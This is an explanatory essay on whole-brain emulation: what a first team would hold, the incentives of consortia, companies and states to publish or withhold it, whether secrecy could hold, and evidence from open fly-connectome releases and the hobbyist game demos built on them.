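# Publishing Whole-Brain Emulation: Who Would Share It, and What Open Release Would Do to Research

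## What a brain emulation consists of, and which parts could be published

Whole-brain emulation is the proposed construction of a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough that the model behaves as that brain does. The usual plan begins with a preserved brain. Technicians would slice and image it, software would trace its nerve cells and the connections between them, and more software would turn the resulting map into a running network. Nobody has done this for a human, and even existing simulations of worms reproduce crawling poorly. But work on small animals has gone far enough that researchers now estimate when a human emulation could be built and how much it would cost. The first team to succeed could publish everything it had made, some of it, or nothing. The consequences of each choice would depend on what the team had, because an emulation consists of several separate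 things, and outsiders could do far more with some of them than with others.

### Emulation and imitation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a broad survey of the field, distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation gives the same outputs as its target, given the same starting conditions and inputs, by any method. An emulation produces those outputs by going through the same internal causal steps as its target, down to a chosen level of biological detail.

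Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary, which would reproduce the diarist's style and opinions well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so many different brains could have written the same pages. Anyone can build an imitation of a person from their published words, but an emulation requires data from inside the person's brain.

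How much detail a brain emulation needs is still an open question. The web version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum of nearly all the neurons, wiring accurate to the level of the synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another), a variety of cell types, and timing fine enough to follow single spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send. This minimum doesn't include learning, so a model could meet it and be unable to remember anything. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons requires more before he calls an emulation biologically faithful, including connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body.

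### Recording, mapping and modelling

The survey divides the work into three capabilities. The first is recording the activity of a living brain. Inserted electrodes time each spike to the millisecond but reach a few thousand cells at most. Researchers can also engineer neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope, which captures about a million cells in a mouse but is usually too slow to separate one spike from the next. Modellers use the recordings to set the adjustable numbers in a model and then to test it. No one has yet recorded every neuron in any animal at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron individually in a human.

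The wiring is mapped after death, which avoids most of those limits because fixed tissue stays still for as long as the microscopes need. Researchers cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. The largest so far by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced in September 2026. Electron microscope images leave out most of the chemistry, though, such as which receptors sit at which synapse, and that chemistry helps determine how strongly one neuron drives another.

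Modelling joins the two kinds of data. A fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 is simple enough to describe in full. Each of its 127,400 neurons has a voltage that drifts back towards a resting level. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires. The size of the push that neuron A gives neuron B is

push = sign × number of synapses from A to B × W

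The sign is positive if A's predicted chemical messenger excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them. The synapse count comes from the connectome. W is one constant for the whole brain and the only number the team fitted. They chose the value at which making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second brought a feeding motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. That result is striking for a model with one fitted number, but it is narrow because the tests concerned feeding and grooming, the model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and the model does not learn.

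At the other end of the scale, a group at Fudan University in China has run a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI). Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The group had no human connectome, so it estimated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of the lead scientist's head. Computing power is evidently not the main obstacle. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which also concludes that measuring one human brain well enough is harder than running a network of its size.

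The table gives the position for four species, with figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

| | Worm (*C. elegans*) | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 300 | about 140,000 in the brain | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Recorded at once, cell by cell | about 50% | about 1% | 1–2% | hundreds of cells |
| Wiring mapped | about ten animals | one female brain; one male brain and nerve cord | 1 mm³, partly corrected | 1 mm³, mostly uncorrected |
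| Furthest model | crawling in a virtual body | whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming | about 230,000 neurons of visual cortex | full neuron count, estimated wiring |
| Mapping cost per neuron | $16,500 (1986 map) | about $100 | over $1,000 | no whole-brain figure |

Nearly all the cost of mapping a mouse brain comes from correcting errors in the tracing of its neurons. A fly neuron takes a proofreader 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough, partly because a newer tracing program cuts the human labour about eightyfold. He expects a well-tested emulation of a fly or a fish larva within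 three to eight years, a mouse emulation for about $1 billion in the 2030s, and the first human emulation for tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s.

The human figure deserves little weight. In the same essay, he estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, so the lower total assumes prices fall first. He also allows for a tenfold error in cost and a delay of 20 to 50 years. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle whose staff contributed to the survey, also estimated that human emulation was a few decades away.

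### What the first team would hold

The scan is the recorded structure of one brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human scan at the resolution needed for tracing would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression. Schons puts all the world's data storage in 2025 at tens to hundreds of zettabytes, so publishing a human scan would probably mean publishing the traced map, not the images. An outsider with the map alone could study anatomy and compare one brain with another, but could not run an emulation of anyone. The map would become more useful over time, because every later improvement in modelling would apply to scans already published. Even crude modelling can produce some behaviour from a map. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reported that programmers used the male fly's wiring to control the video game Doom within days of the wiring's release, with input and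 output rules they invented themselves.

Those rules were a rough stand-in for the translation method, the models and procedures that turn a scan into a working simulation. Shiu's formula is a primitive example. A human version would have to do much more, because it would have to derive each cell's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, with no recording of the whole brain to correct it. There is some evidence that this can work. In mouse cortex, Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning such rules in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can collect both kinds of data, and then applying them to mammals. A laboratory with its own microscopes and a preserved brain might want the translation method more than anything else on the list. Someone with a laptop could do little more with it than try it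 on published animal scans.

The simulator is the program that advances the emulation's equations through time, typically in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. It can't emulate a person without a scan of their brain. Free simulators such as NEST and NEURON have existed for years, and a better one would mostly save its users time and electricity.

A hardware design might be worth more, because large brain models spend most of their time moving data between chips. In their web version, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified human model would need about 10 exaflops (10 billion billion operations a second) and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. Schons translates that into roughly 20,000 GPUs, which would still be slowed by moving data between them. A chip designed to reduce this delay could make the same model much cheaper to run. But an outsider would need access to a chip factory to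 use the design, and a brain model to run on the chip.

The simulated body supplies sensation and carries out movement. NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fruit fly, has 65 body segments and 122 independent ways of moving. Without an emulated brain, a virtual human body is a tool for biomechanics, animation or robotics. Researchers disagree about how closely it must match the body of the person whose brain was scanned. Some argue that a generic body will do, since people lose limbs and organs and remain themselves. Others point out that motor skills fit one particular set of muscles and that the body's hormones shape temperament. If the second group is right, the body model would contain private facts about the person, and publishing it would reveal them.

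The mind file is the saved state of an emulation, which can be copied and restarted. Anyone who has the file, the simulator and enough computers can run a person. They need no microscope, brain tissue or neuroscience, because the file already contains the results of scanning and translation. If the file is close in size to the working memory that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, it would take up a few petabytes, roughly a millionth of the raw scan, and fit on a couple of hundred large hard disks. Their estimate leaves out long-term learning, so a real file could be bigger. Even so, the mind file is among the easier parts to copy, whether for publication or theft, and it is the part that people without expertise could do the most with.

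The last item is the knowledge that emulation works, and at what level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power a human emulation would need ran from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on whether the model needs only neurons and synapses or must include molecules. A team that announced success and described its computer would remove most of that uncertainty for everyone else. The announcement could also attract funding. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that an emulated mouse would set off massive investment in human-scale work. Unlike a file, this knowledge can be withheld only if the team tells nobody that it succeeded, including, presumably, most of the people who paid for the project.

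### Two standards of success

"The first human emulation" could mean two quite different achievements. One is a model that matches a brain over seconds. ZAPBench, the current benchmark for larval zebrafish, tests this kind of match. A program receives ten seconds of activity from about 70,000 neurons and must predict the next thirty seconds. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that a model's errors in such comparisons should be no larger than the living brain's own variation from trial to trial.

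The other achievement is a model that learns and lives as a person over years, which success by the first standard does not guarantee. Different parameter values can produce the same activity for a while, and small errors compound. The computing estimates above also describe models without long-term changes at the synapse, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that such models could not form new memories. Recordings could not confirm that an emulation stays accurate over years, because the longest recordings in any species cover at most a hundredth of the animal's lifespan. Instead, people able to judge the emulation's conduct would have to spend years with it.

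What a team gives away by publishing depends heavily on which standard its model has met. A model that stays accurate for seconds is a research instrument that other laboratories could test, correct and improve, but hardly anyone could put it to work. It might not be a copy of any particular person, since Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, built from data pooled from many brains and without any individual's memories. A model that stays accurate for years could hold a job, and anyone with the mind file could run as many copies as their computers could support. It could also have its own wishes about being published.

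An emulation could fall between the two standards. If it stayed faithful for an hour but kept no lasting memories, its owner could restart it from the same file every hour and get an hour's skilled work each time, so a model that cannot learn may still be harmful to release. The seconds standard will almost certainly be met first, while the work still looks like ordinary neuroscience and the habit of sharing data is strong. A team that published its scan, simulator and translation method at that stage would have little left to withhold later except the rules by which synapses change and the mind file itself.

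## Would the first team publish?

Whoever pays for the first human emulation will probably have more say over its release than the scientists who build it. A publicly funded consortium, a company and a state would gain and lose different things by publishing, and any of them might publish one part and keep another private. Projects often involve more than one kind of organization. For example, Google made the 2026 fly map with Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory run by a medical charity, and they released it as open data.

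### Public money and scientific credit

Academic neuroscientists already work under rules that favour release. Since January 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic biomedicine, has required applicants to file a plan for sharing the data behind their findings, with exceptions for legal, ethical and technical reasons. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Research Roadmap Innovation Domains* (2025) describes plans for a data commons that would join existing repositories under shared standards, and for a separate store for maps of neural connections (connectomes). A consortium with NIH funding would need a reason to keep its connectome private.

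Funders wrote their data-sharing rules with research data in mind, so the rules fit a connectome well and software less clearly. A mind file is about as personal as data can be, which would give the first team a better reason to withhold it. The rules' ethical exception could therefore cover the part most useful to outsiders.

Researchers also hurry to describe their results in public, because they get credit for being first. But a team can get that credit without releasing everything, and if it keeps its data for another year, it can write the follow-up papers too.

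The need to be believed adds some pressure to publish. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed and fed under the partial control of a brain model. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), its chief executive, Andregg, credited the fly with 91% behavioural accuracy, the score Shiu's brain model had achieved in 2024 without a body. Two days later, the company's more cautious *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) said that the team had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, and warned readers not to take the result as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, complained in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) that viral posts had claimed more than the science supported, and asked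 for agreed definitions and measures of success.

A claim to have emulated a human would meet more doubt than this, since a good imitation could pass any test based only on conversation. Outsiders would have to examine the model's internal workings, but the team could limit access to a few examiners. They could run the model on the team's own premises, or supply brain tissue whose activity they had recorded but never shown to the team. Carboncopies is developing a contest along these lines. Its software generates artificial brain samples containing a circuit that the organisers know completely, and entrants try to recover that circuit. Such a contest could score a team's results while its translation method stayed private. The need for verification is therefore a strong argument for gated access but a fairly weak one for open release.

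### A company's sums

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) point out that an emulation would take vastly more computing to develop than to run. Its creators could therefore profit by selling its services at scale, unless the system were open source. In their example, an invented organisation called OpenMind builds an emulation, Emma, from scans of thousands of volunteers. OpenMind puts copies of Emma through about ten billion subjective years of testing before general release. A customer who then hires one copy for a year uses only a year's worth of computing, because nobody has to repeat the tests.

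Some round, invented numbers show what follows. Suppose development costs $20 billion, running one copy for a year costs $20,000, and employers will pay $100,000 for a year of its work. The owner recovers its investment after

$20 billion ÷ ($100,000 − $20,000) = 250,000 copy-years

or, say, 250,000 copies working for one year. With a million copies at work the owner would make $80 billion a year.

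Now suppose the owner publishes the mind file and the simulator on the first day. Anyone with enough computers can offer the same worker, and competition pushes the price down towards $20,000. The owner never gets its $20 billion back. Employers, rather than the owner, keep the $80 billion a year. For a public funder, this is a good argument for release, since it would have spent $20 billion once to save employers $80 billion every year, although some of those employers would be abroad.

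Publishing would hurt companies that own many computers less than others. If computers were scarce, a copy's work would sell for more than the copy cost to run, and the owners of the computers would collect the difference. A company that rents out computing, as Google does, could give away an emulation and still earn money from people running it.

The example depends heavily on the running cost, and $20,000 a year is far below what current hardware would allow. At Schons's figure of roughly 20,000 GPUs for one human model, and an invented rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, a copy would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. That cost would have to fall about 3,500-fold before the owner could break even on a $100,000 salary. A company that published before then would lose few immediate sales, but it would give up the sales it hoped to make later, which are why its investors would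 have funded it.

A more basic objection, from the summary of *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, is that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. If an AI system did the same job for $10,000 a year, nobody would pay $20,000 for the emulation, whether or not its owner had published it. The objection seems right for most office work, because engineers can redesign an AI system to make it cheaper, while an emulation has to keep working the way a brain does.

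A company could still sell emulation to people who want to be emulated. Andregg gives "uploading" as one of Eon's three aims, along with treating brain disease and discovering the algorithms that evolution produced. An uploading business would keep different things private: its scanners and translation method, which would give it an advantage over rivals, and its clients' mind files, which the clients would hardly want published. It might be willing to release a simulator, since clients would worry less about depending on one firm if their files could run elsewhere.

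### States

Private investors seem unlikely to fund the whole effort. Flourish, an AI start-up with an interest in the brain, reportedly raised $500 million in June 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). That is a lot for this field, but Schons expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions. One commenter in a 2026 forum debate on emulation doubted that an emulated mouse would bring in enough revenue to attract the next round of venture capital. Governments are the obvious alternative. Bradley and Saad note that Australia, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States have supported large brain projects.

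A government that used emulations for its own work wouldn't need customers or the approval of other scientists. It could copy one excellent intelligence analyst or weapons engineer a thousand times, and publishing the file would let its adversaries do the same. In Bradley and Saad's story, OpenMind is technically a non-profit with high ideals, but it still prepares special editions of Emma for militaries and totalitarian regimes. Governments can also stop others from publishing. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid a patent applicant to disclose an invention if disclosure would harm national security.

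States do have some reasons to publish. One is prestige, although a government could get most of that from an announcement and a demonstration. A government that had fallen behind might also release its work to reduce the value of a rival's lead. Still, a state seems the least likely of the three to publish a working human emulation. Even a government that had paid for public research on flies and mice for twenty years might classify the work once a human model began to look useful.

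### What the field has promised

The clearest prediction of openness comes from Carboncopies. In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, Wong (2024) wrote that "the entire emulation process in its early stages will be open-source" and that leading experts would watch it closely. The article is meant to reassure the public, and Carboncopies does not control who succeeds first. The forecast also covers only the "early stages", so the policy could change later. The foundation's own conduct is consistent with the forecast, since it invites collaborators onto all its research projects and publishes draft sections of a new emulation roadmap for public comment.

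Zanichelli and colleagues have gone further with their own material, releasing 24 datasets containing 2,086 data points alongside their report, as well as the figures and the code of a calculator that estimates the cost of an emulation project. Every formula in the calculator is documented, so a sceptic can change an assumption and see how the total changes. Such estimates had previously been scattered across private spreadsheets and informal conversations. The release was generous but easy to make, because sharing a cost estimate doesn't carry the risk that an emulation could be copied or put to work against its will.

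Eon's position is less clear. Andregg presented emulation as an alternative to a future in which a few laboratories build opaque AI systems, which sounds like an argument for openness. But neither of the company's March statements promises to release a future emulation. Eon did say it would share a draft framework for judging how faithful an emulation is. It has also published its brain-model code, though The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had not released the new link to the body.

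None of this binds anyone to publish a human emulation. A promise to publish would be easiest to make at the start of a project, before anybody knows what the results are worth. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported a plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it. A project at that stage can still write release terms into its grants and its volunteers' consent forms. This would be much harder for a company that has already sold shares on the expectation of exclusive ownership.

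### Whether secrecy could hold

A team that decided to withhold its work would then have to keep it secret. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on the forum LessWrong in mid-2026 and apparently written by the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, argues that a leakproof project is implausible. A human emulation would be by far the most complex thing anyone had ever built, and the work would take many years and might stall partway. Meanwhile, the team would accumulate methods, tools and confidence about what is possible. These tend to leak, partly because people change jobs and partly because outsiders who hear that something can be done try to do it themselves. The author sets a strict standard for secrecy because even partial emulations could help AI developers. A team that only wanted to stay a year or two ahead of its competitors could tolerate many leaks.

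Files, staff and news of the success would get out in different ways, and the team could do more about some than others. A mind file's size would give it some protection. A thief with a steady 10-gigabit connection would need about nine days to copy each petabyte, and a competent security team ought to notice. Size would be less of an obstacle to an insider with access to the backup disks. It wouldn't protect the translation method either, since Shiu's version fits on one line and even a human version would probably be tiny compared with the mind file.

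Staff are harder to contain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation worldwide, so a serious secret project would have to hire a noticeable fraction of the field, and their former colleagues would see them go quiet. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Staff may also leave. In Bradley and Saad's story, the OpenMind employees who raise ethical concerns about creating emulations tend to leave quietly for other jobs. Real employees in that position would know enough to help a rival and have a motive to talk to a journalist. Managers could limit what each person knows, but this would slow the work, because the people who image, trace and model a brain have to find one another's mistakes.

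The scanning would also be hard to hide. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 plan for a mouse connectome called for 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years, and a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons. Even with much faster microscopes, a team would need so many that the suppliers would notice. Wong suggests that unusual power use and hardware purchases would give away a malicious emulation. That reasoning applies better to a secret project's microscopes than to its computers, because several AI companies already own far more than 20,000 GPUs and one more large data centre would attract little attention.

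Rivals could learn that emulation works without any theft or resignation. Carboncopies expects working examples, from brain data to a running model, to cause "explosive growth in the field". The number of groups able to respond is also rising. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for a fruit fly connectome, now wants to spread the method across biology. A company selling emulated labour could still hide its success by describing the product as an ordinary AI system, and customers who judged it only by its work might never know.

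History gives some support to both sides. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb from the public until August 1945, while Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, was passing the design to the Soviet Union. British government cryptographers had worked out public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, by 1973 and kept it secret until 1997. But American academics had invented it independently by 1977, so the secrecy protected a lead of only a few years.

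Two replies to the LessWrong post question how much there would be to leak. One commenter thought the problem "mostly moot", because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from brain research. Another argued that thousands of published studies already describe the circuits of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that a whole-brain map would add little to what those studies show about how the cortex learns. Both comments concern what AI developers could take from the work, but a competitor trying to build its own human emulation would still badly want the translation method.

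A better case for secrecy starts from a possibility the post allows, that a project could finish quickly if other groups had already solved much of the problem. A short project is easier to keep secret. Many of the ingredients are already public. Bradley and Saad list five open platforms for brain simulation, and Schons credits the falling cost of mapping to tools from several sources, including Google Research and E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory. A secret programme running from today's fly models to a human emulation in the 2040s would almost certainly leak. But a team that took public maps, public simulators and a published theory of synapses, then spent eighteen months working privately on the last missing piece, would have a fair chance of keeping it secret.

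## Evidence from earlier releases: fly brains, laboratory mice and genes

Nobody has released a human emulation, but neuroscientists have freely released wiring diagrams of several small brains, and economists have measured what happened when access to mice, cells and genes became easier or harder. The fly brain releases are the closest precedent in content, but they have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the later work would have happened without them. The economic studies are better at estimating this, but the materials they cover have much less in common with a person.

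### A worm built in the open

On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a new year's resolution to simulate the whole brain of the worm *C. elegans*. By early 2011 he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience graduate student, had assembled a team. Their project, OpenWorm, aimed to build a complete and realistic worm as open-source software, with contributors from many institutions. It published papers and model updates for a few years and held a conference in Paris. According to a 2025 history in the magazine Asterisk, OpenWorm had made no substantial progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation in the previous ten years.

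The worm's wiring had been public since 1986, and OpenWorm gave its software away, but researchers still lacked measurements of how each neuron responds to its inputs. At the time, they took these measurements by placing electrodes by hand, on about three neurons at once. David Dalrymple, who ran a parallel worm project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he gave up the project in 2012.

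The article's author is building a worm simulation with newer microscopes and so has some incentive to blame the older ones, but the explanation is convincing. Volunteers could improve a program they had downloaded, but the measurements they needed had never been made. If the first team to emulate a human brain published only its simulator, outsiders would face much the same problem.

### The 2024 fly map and its rules

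The FlyWire consortium published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain in October 2024. The consortium included 287 researchers from more than 76 laboratories, plus volunteers from the public, according to *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, an announcement by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. Together they spent about 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing of some 140,000 neurons.

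FlyWire wrote its rules for competing laboratories that had to do a lot of tedious work for one another. Any fly neurobiology laboratory could apply to join, and members saw every correction as soon as someone made it. But under the principles that FlyWire issued in 2023, a member who wanted to publish an unreleased neuron needed the consent of every laboratory that had identified it or made more than 10% of the edits to it. A month's silence counted as consent. Members could not pass unreleased information to outsiders, who could see only snapshots of the map. One of these, version 630, recorded the map as it stood on 21 March 2023, according to FlyWire's citing guidelines. Anyone may use the published data with a citation, but the licence forbids commercial use.

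Other projects have since asked for less in return for their data. Fish1's *Open Access Policy*, which covers a fish connectome, requires a citation but not co-authorship for independent discoveries. It credits contributors through a public log of every edit.

FlyWire's terms were open enough to attract many users. FlyWire (2025) reported in workshop slides that Codex, its website for searching the map, had more than 53,000 users between March 2023 and September 2025. They made about 1.5 million searches. Each of the top 100 users made more than 6,613, and each of the top 1,000 made more than 469. The top 1,000, about 2% of all users, must therefore have made at least 72% of the searches, while some 43,000 people made about 18 or fewer each. Some of the heaviest users may have been running scripts. Even so, open access seems to have brought in tens of thousands of visitors and perhaps a thousand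 serious users, which is a lot for a field as small as fly neuroscience.

### What one laboratory did with the map

The best-known use of the map is the brain model by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Alongside the rule for the push that one neuron gives another, the model has an equation for how each neuron's voltage changes over time:

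rate of change of voltage = (input − height above resting level) ÷ 20 milliseconds

The neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45. The fitted value of W is 0.275 millivolts, and a spike arriving through one excitatory synapse adds that much to the neuron's input. The input fades within a few milliseconds, faster than the voltage can respond, so the spike raises the voltage by only about 0.04 millivolts. With these values, roughly 160 synapses would have to be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

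Almost everything specific to the fly comes from the wiring. The team tested whether the wiring mattered by shuffling the connection strengths at random while keeping the same overall spread of strong and weak ones. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made a feeding neuron fire in every simulation with the real strengths, but in one simulation out of 100 with the shuffled strengths.

The largest test used living flies. The team engineered flies so that light would switch on one chosen type of neuron, then watched whether the fly extended its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. They tested 106 types. The model had predicted that 11 would cause extension, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most neurons have nothing to do with feeding, so predicting "no" every time would have scored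 87%. The model was right on 84% of its predictions outside this test, and on 91% of all 164.

A few of the predictions were new. Researchers had thought that one class of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding except when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts. The model also missed at least one cell type that probably works by inhibiting other inhibitory neurons. Its neurons start out silent, so inhibiting them has no effect.

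Other scientists soon used the model for their own questions. Shiu and colleagues describe one group that stimulated walking and sugar-sensing neurons together and correctly identified cells that control walking, which the original study had not covered. Open release is supposed to work this way, with one group paying for the map, another building a model on it, and a third answering a question that neither had asked.

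### Eon's fly, and the part it kept back

Shiu now runs engineering at Eon Systems, whose virtual fly of March 2026 joined his model to a published virtual body. According to Eon, the program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. First, it turns an event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds. Next, the program reads a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into orders such as turning or walking faster. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then move the limbs. The video also showed activity in a model of the fly's visual system, but Eon called it somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on the fly's behavior.

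Critics focused on how much of the fly's behaviour came from the body rather than the brain model. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that the video would have looked much the same if the brain model had been replaced with a short script that made the fly groom if dusty, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* went further, claiming that even a random number generator could produce fly-like behaviour through a body already programmed to balance and walk. It called for open-source code and data that others could audit. Eon had not released the link between brain and body, which was the part the critics most needed to see.

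Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested the idea without Eon's code. Her team used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to train a network linking a simulation of a worm's wiring to a virtual fly body. The combination walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the project had begun only in December and that Brunton released it about two weeks after Eon's announcement. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a group at Janelia, said that without the specifics nobody could tell whether Eon's fly was more accurate than a random network. Shiu partly agreed, saying it was fair to call it less than a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". The Transmitter's article says the company joined the parts by reinforcement learning, while Eon's own post describes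 links chosen by hand, a discrepancy that publishing the code would have resolved.

Neither of the two accuracy figures that circulated with the video measured the fly in it. Andregg's 91% was the 2024 model's overall score. The 95% comes from *The Innermost Loop*, the newsletter of Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, which said the 2024 model had predicted "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Human Progress reprinted the passage in *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Futurism reported the figure as accuracy on the movements of a simulated fly, although the 2024 model had no body to move. The figure most likely originated in the test of 106 cell types, where 101 correct answers make 95.3%. Readers could trace both numbers only because Shiu's team had published its results in enough detail for others to count them again.

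### September 2026: the hobbyists arrive

The male fly's wiring map had been public for eleven months before the games began. HHMI Janelia's *Release notes* (2026) date the first version to 5 October 2025 and version 1.0, with minor corrections, to 8 June 2026. The licence allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user gives credit. On 3 September Google Research announced the map of 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and a paper appeared in the journal *Cell*.

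Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly moving around Minecraft with simulated neurons influencing its movement, according to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). The Doom project, by Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Oklahoma, followed a day or two later. Other people soon used the wiring to play Super Mario 64, Beat Saber and Counter-Strike. One developer made hundreds of failed attempts to teach it to parallel park. By 26 September, a list linked in Webb's *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (2026) had hundreds of demos. Geekweek's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty* reported more than ten thousand downloads a day from FlyWire's Codex.

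AI coding tools made much of this possible. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, Jessica Paquette called her Mario project "literally 100% vibe coded with GPT Astra", meaning that she told OpenAI's model what she wanted and it wrote the program. Wormuth also used an OpenAI tool. In Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), Princeton research scientist Arie Matsliah said that the maps had come out just as such tools had become good enough to build a simulation from a few simple prompts.

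The nerve cord also helped, because it carries the brain's commands towards the muscles and gives programmers a natural place to connect a body. But it can't explain the timing, since the October 2025 version already included it. Most plausibly, Google's publicity reached many people who had recently become able to use the data. Neither the publicity nor this new ability would have been enough alone. Nelson Spruston, Janelia's executive director, told the same newspaper that he "certainly did not imagine this kind of application", although he was pleased by it and credited open science.

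Several of the projects worked by stimulating the neurons that register harm in a real fly. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* describes how Wormuth's game converts each frame into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals to the fly's light-sensing cells. When the player takes damage, the program sends a pulse to two dopamine neurons involved in learning from punishment. The pulse changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre. Wormuth warned that he had no evidence that the model was learning to survive longer, and an earlier version had failed tests of simple conditioning.

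His next project gave the fly $100 to trade in bitcoin. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) describes how a profit activated fifteen reward neurons and a loss activated two that respond to unpleasant stimuli. After a day, the fly was about a dollar ahead. Somebody else felt sorry for the flies and built them a heaven of flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. Webb was uneasy about the craze but thought it unlikely that the model could feel anything. The licence requires only that users give credit, so anyone who objected to these projects could not use it to stop them.

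These projects also relied less on the fly's brain than their videos suggested. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) looked for the source code and found that most of the demos he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber player had trained so heavily on one track that it could not play others, and it made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, or adjusted the wiring itself until it performed the task. In those cases, he wrote, the connectome was "beside the point". Getting a whole loop to work through an intact connectome is still a research problem. Mineault still welcomed the public interest and thought some real science might come of it.

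He could check the demos because many of the hobbyists had published their code. They were more open with their code than Eon had been in March.

Scientists were using the map too. Its makers had compared it with the earlier female map and matched 7,319 cell types across the two. Qubit reports that only 114 of these differed between the sexes, while another 262 types existed only in males and 69 only in females. Nobody could have made that comparison without the 2024 release. Three companion papers used the male map to study vision, taste and social behaviour. One month of games and a few papers can't establish how much research the release caused, because there is no second fly map that Janelia kept private for comparison.

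### Mice, cells and genes

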